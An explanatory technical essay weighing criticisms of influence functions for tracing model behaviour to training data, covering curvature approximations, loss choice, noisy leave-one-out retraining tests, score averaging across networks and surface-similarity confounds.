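Critics give several reasons why influence scores go wrong, some of which are better supported than others.

Li and colleagues argue that the curvature correction has almost no benefit in large language models. The Hessian of a large fine-tuned model is close to zero in most directions, so after damping adds a constant λ, its inverse is close to 1/λ times the identity matrix. The influence function then reduces to a gradient dot product. Their results are consistent with this, since LiSSA and the dot product differ by less than three points in every row of the table.

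The argument is incomplete, because a matrix that is flat in almost every direction can still make a large difference if the gradients lie in the few curved ones. In a direction where the curvature is nine times λ, for example, the correction shrinks a gradient to a tenth of what it would be in a flat direction. In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the gradient of the output lay almost entirely in the curved directions.

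Other experiments suggest that better curvature estimates do help. In the study by Sindlinger and colleagues, K-FAC was the best influence method on all four grammatical patterns, and the dot product was the weakest overall. Kreer and colleagues found that EK-FAC predicted the results of retraining an image classifier better than TRAK or gradient similarity did.

But curvature is not always the main problem. Yu and colleagues improved the scores considerably by switching to the negative log-odds, even with the curvature estimate unchanged. In one case, a document stating the right rule ranked 1,499th out of 1,500 under the ordinary loss, because the highest token scores went to irrelevant item names, and 12th under the log-odds. With EK-FAC, changing the loss and keeping only the top tokens also improved results on the removal test for real facts. Retraining without the top-ranked documents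 reduced the model's accuracy by 46%, compared with 30% before these changes.

Training rarely brings a neural network to the minimum that the influence formula assumes, and fixes such as damping change what the score estimates. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Bae, Ng and colleagues, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, for this criticism.

Li and colleagues tracked their scores during fine-tuning and found that the accuracy of influence functions stayed poor and unstable, while representation similarity worked well throughout. They also note that the parameters kept changing after the losses had leveled off.

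Their most fundamental objection is that changes in parameters don't reflect changes in behavior. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, as fine-tuning it on harmful data. But the share of harmful requests it complied with rose by less than one percentage point after training on the harmless data and by 91 points after training on the harmful data.

This is a weak argument against influence functions, because they multiply the parameter shift an example causes by the gradient of the validation loss, rather than scoring the example by the length of the shift. Two shifts of equal length can therefore get very different or even opposite scores. The experiment does show that the length of a shift would be a poor measure of influence. A linear estimate may also fail when a model's behavior changes this much, but comparing distances doesn't test that.

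In a 2020 paper, Basu, Pope and Feizi called influence functions in deep learning fragile. According to Mlodozeniec and colleagues, that paper is among those that found correlations near zero between influence scores and the results of leaving out one training example.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that leave-one-out tests are "not broken, just noisy". The random difference between two networks trained on the same data is usually much larger than the effect of removing one example. Suppose that removing one X-ray raises the validation loss by 0.01 on average, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. Even a perfect attribution score would barely correlate with the outcome of a single retraining. Distinguishing the effect from zero with reasonable confidence would take about 800 runs with the X-ray and 800 without it.

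Fixing the random seed doesn't remove the noise. Taking out one example can shift all the later ones into different batches, and small differences early in training can lead to a very different network.

When Mlodozeniec and colleagues averaged over many runs, the predicted and actual effects of removing single examples correlated very well. They made these predictions with unrolled differentiation, which follows the whole course of training and takes more computation than influence functions. In a separate experiment on the concrete data, the two methods had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. The removal result therefore supports influence functions only indirectly, and it doesn't show that they work as well in a large language model.

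Averaging scores across networks also helps in practice. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, chosen by either one network's scores or the average scores of ten. Retraining without the images raised test accuracy in both cases, but more when they were chosen by average scores. An engineer with a single knee network could train a few more on the same films and average their scores.

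On CIFAR-10, a newer noise-based method from Kreer and colleagues matched EK-FAC in LDS and did slightly better on the smaller sets of training examples. They attribute its weaker results on a small language model to the difficulty of sampling the parameters properly. On the largest models they timed, the method was about 100 times as fast as EK-FAC for a small set of queries.

The two methods also picked similar or identical training photographs for the same test image, although they make different approximations. This is some evidence that the scores reflect the network and not just the approximation. But the comparison doesn't rule out that the methods agree because both give high scores to images that look like the test image.

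**Surface similarity.** In one failure shown by Li and colleagues, influence functions traced instructions for insider trading to training examples about recycling paper and linear regression. Resemblance can also mislead, as the imitation documents did in Yu and colleagues' tests. BM25 did well in the same tests because the names of the invented functions and the words in the rules were distinctive. Yu and colleagues note that BM25 beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks but not others, and attribute this to differences in the data, questions and tasks.

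A spurious cue is often a surface feature, so a method that favors training examples similar to the test input may retrieve ones with the cue even if the model doesn't rely on it. BM25 would do so without access to the model.

A second network can help show whether the tagged films rank high because the first network relies on the tag or only because they resemble the test image. The engineer could train the second network on the same films with the tag erased, confirm that it ignores the tag, and then compute both networks' rankings of the original tagged films for the same tagged test image. If the tagged arthritic knees rank equally high for both networks, their rank reflects what the films look like. If they rank higher for the network that uses the tag, and do so over several training runs, they are much better candidates for a removal test.
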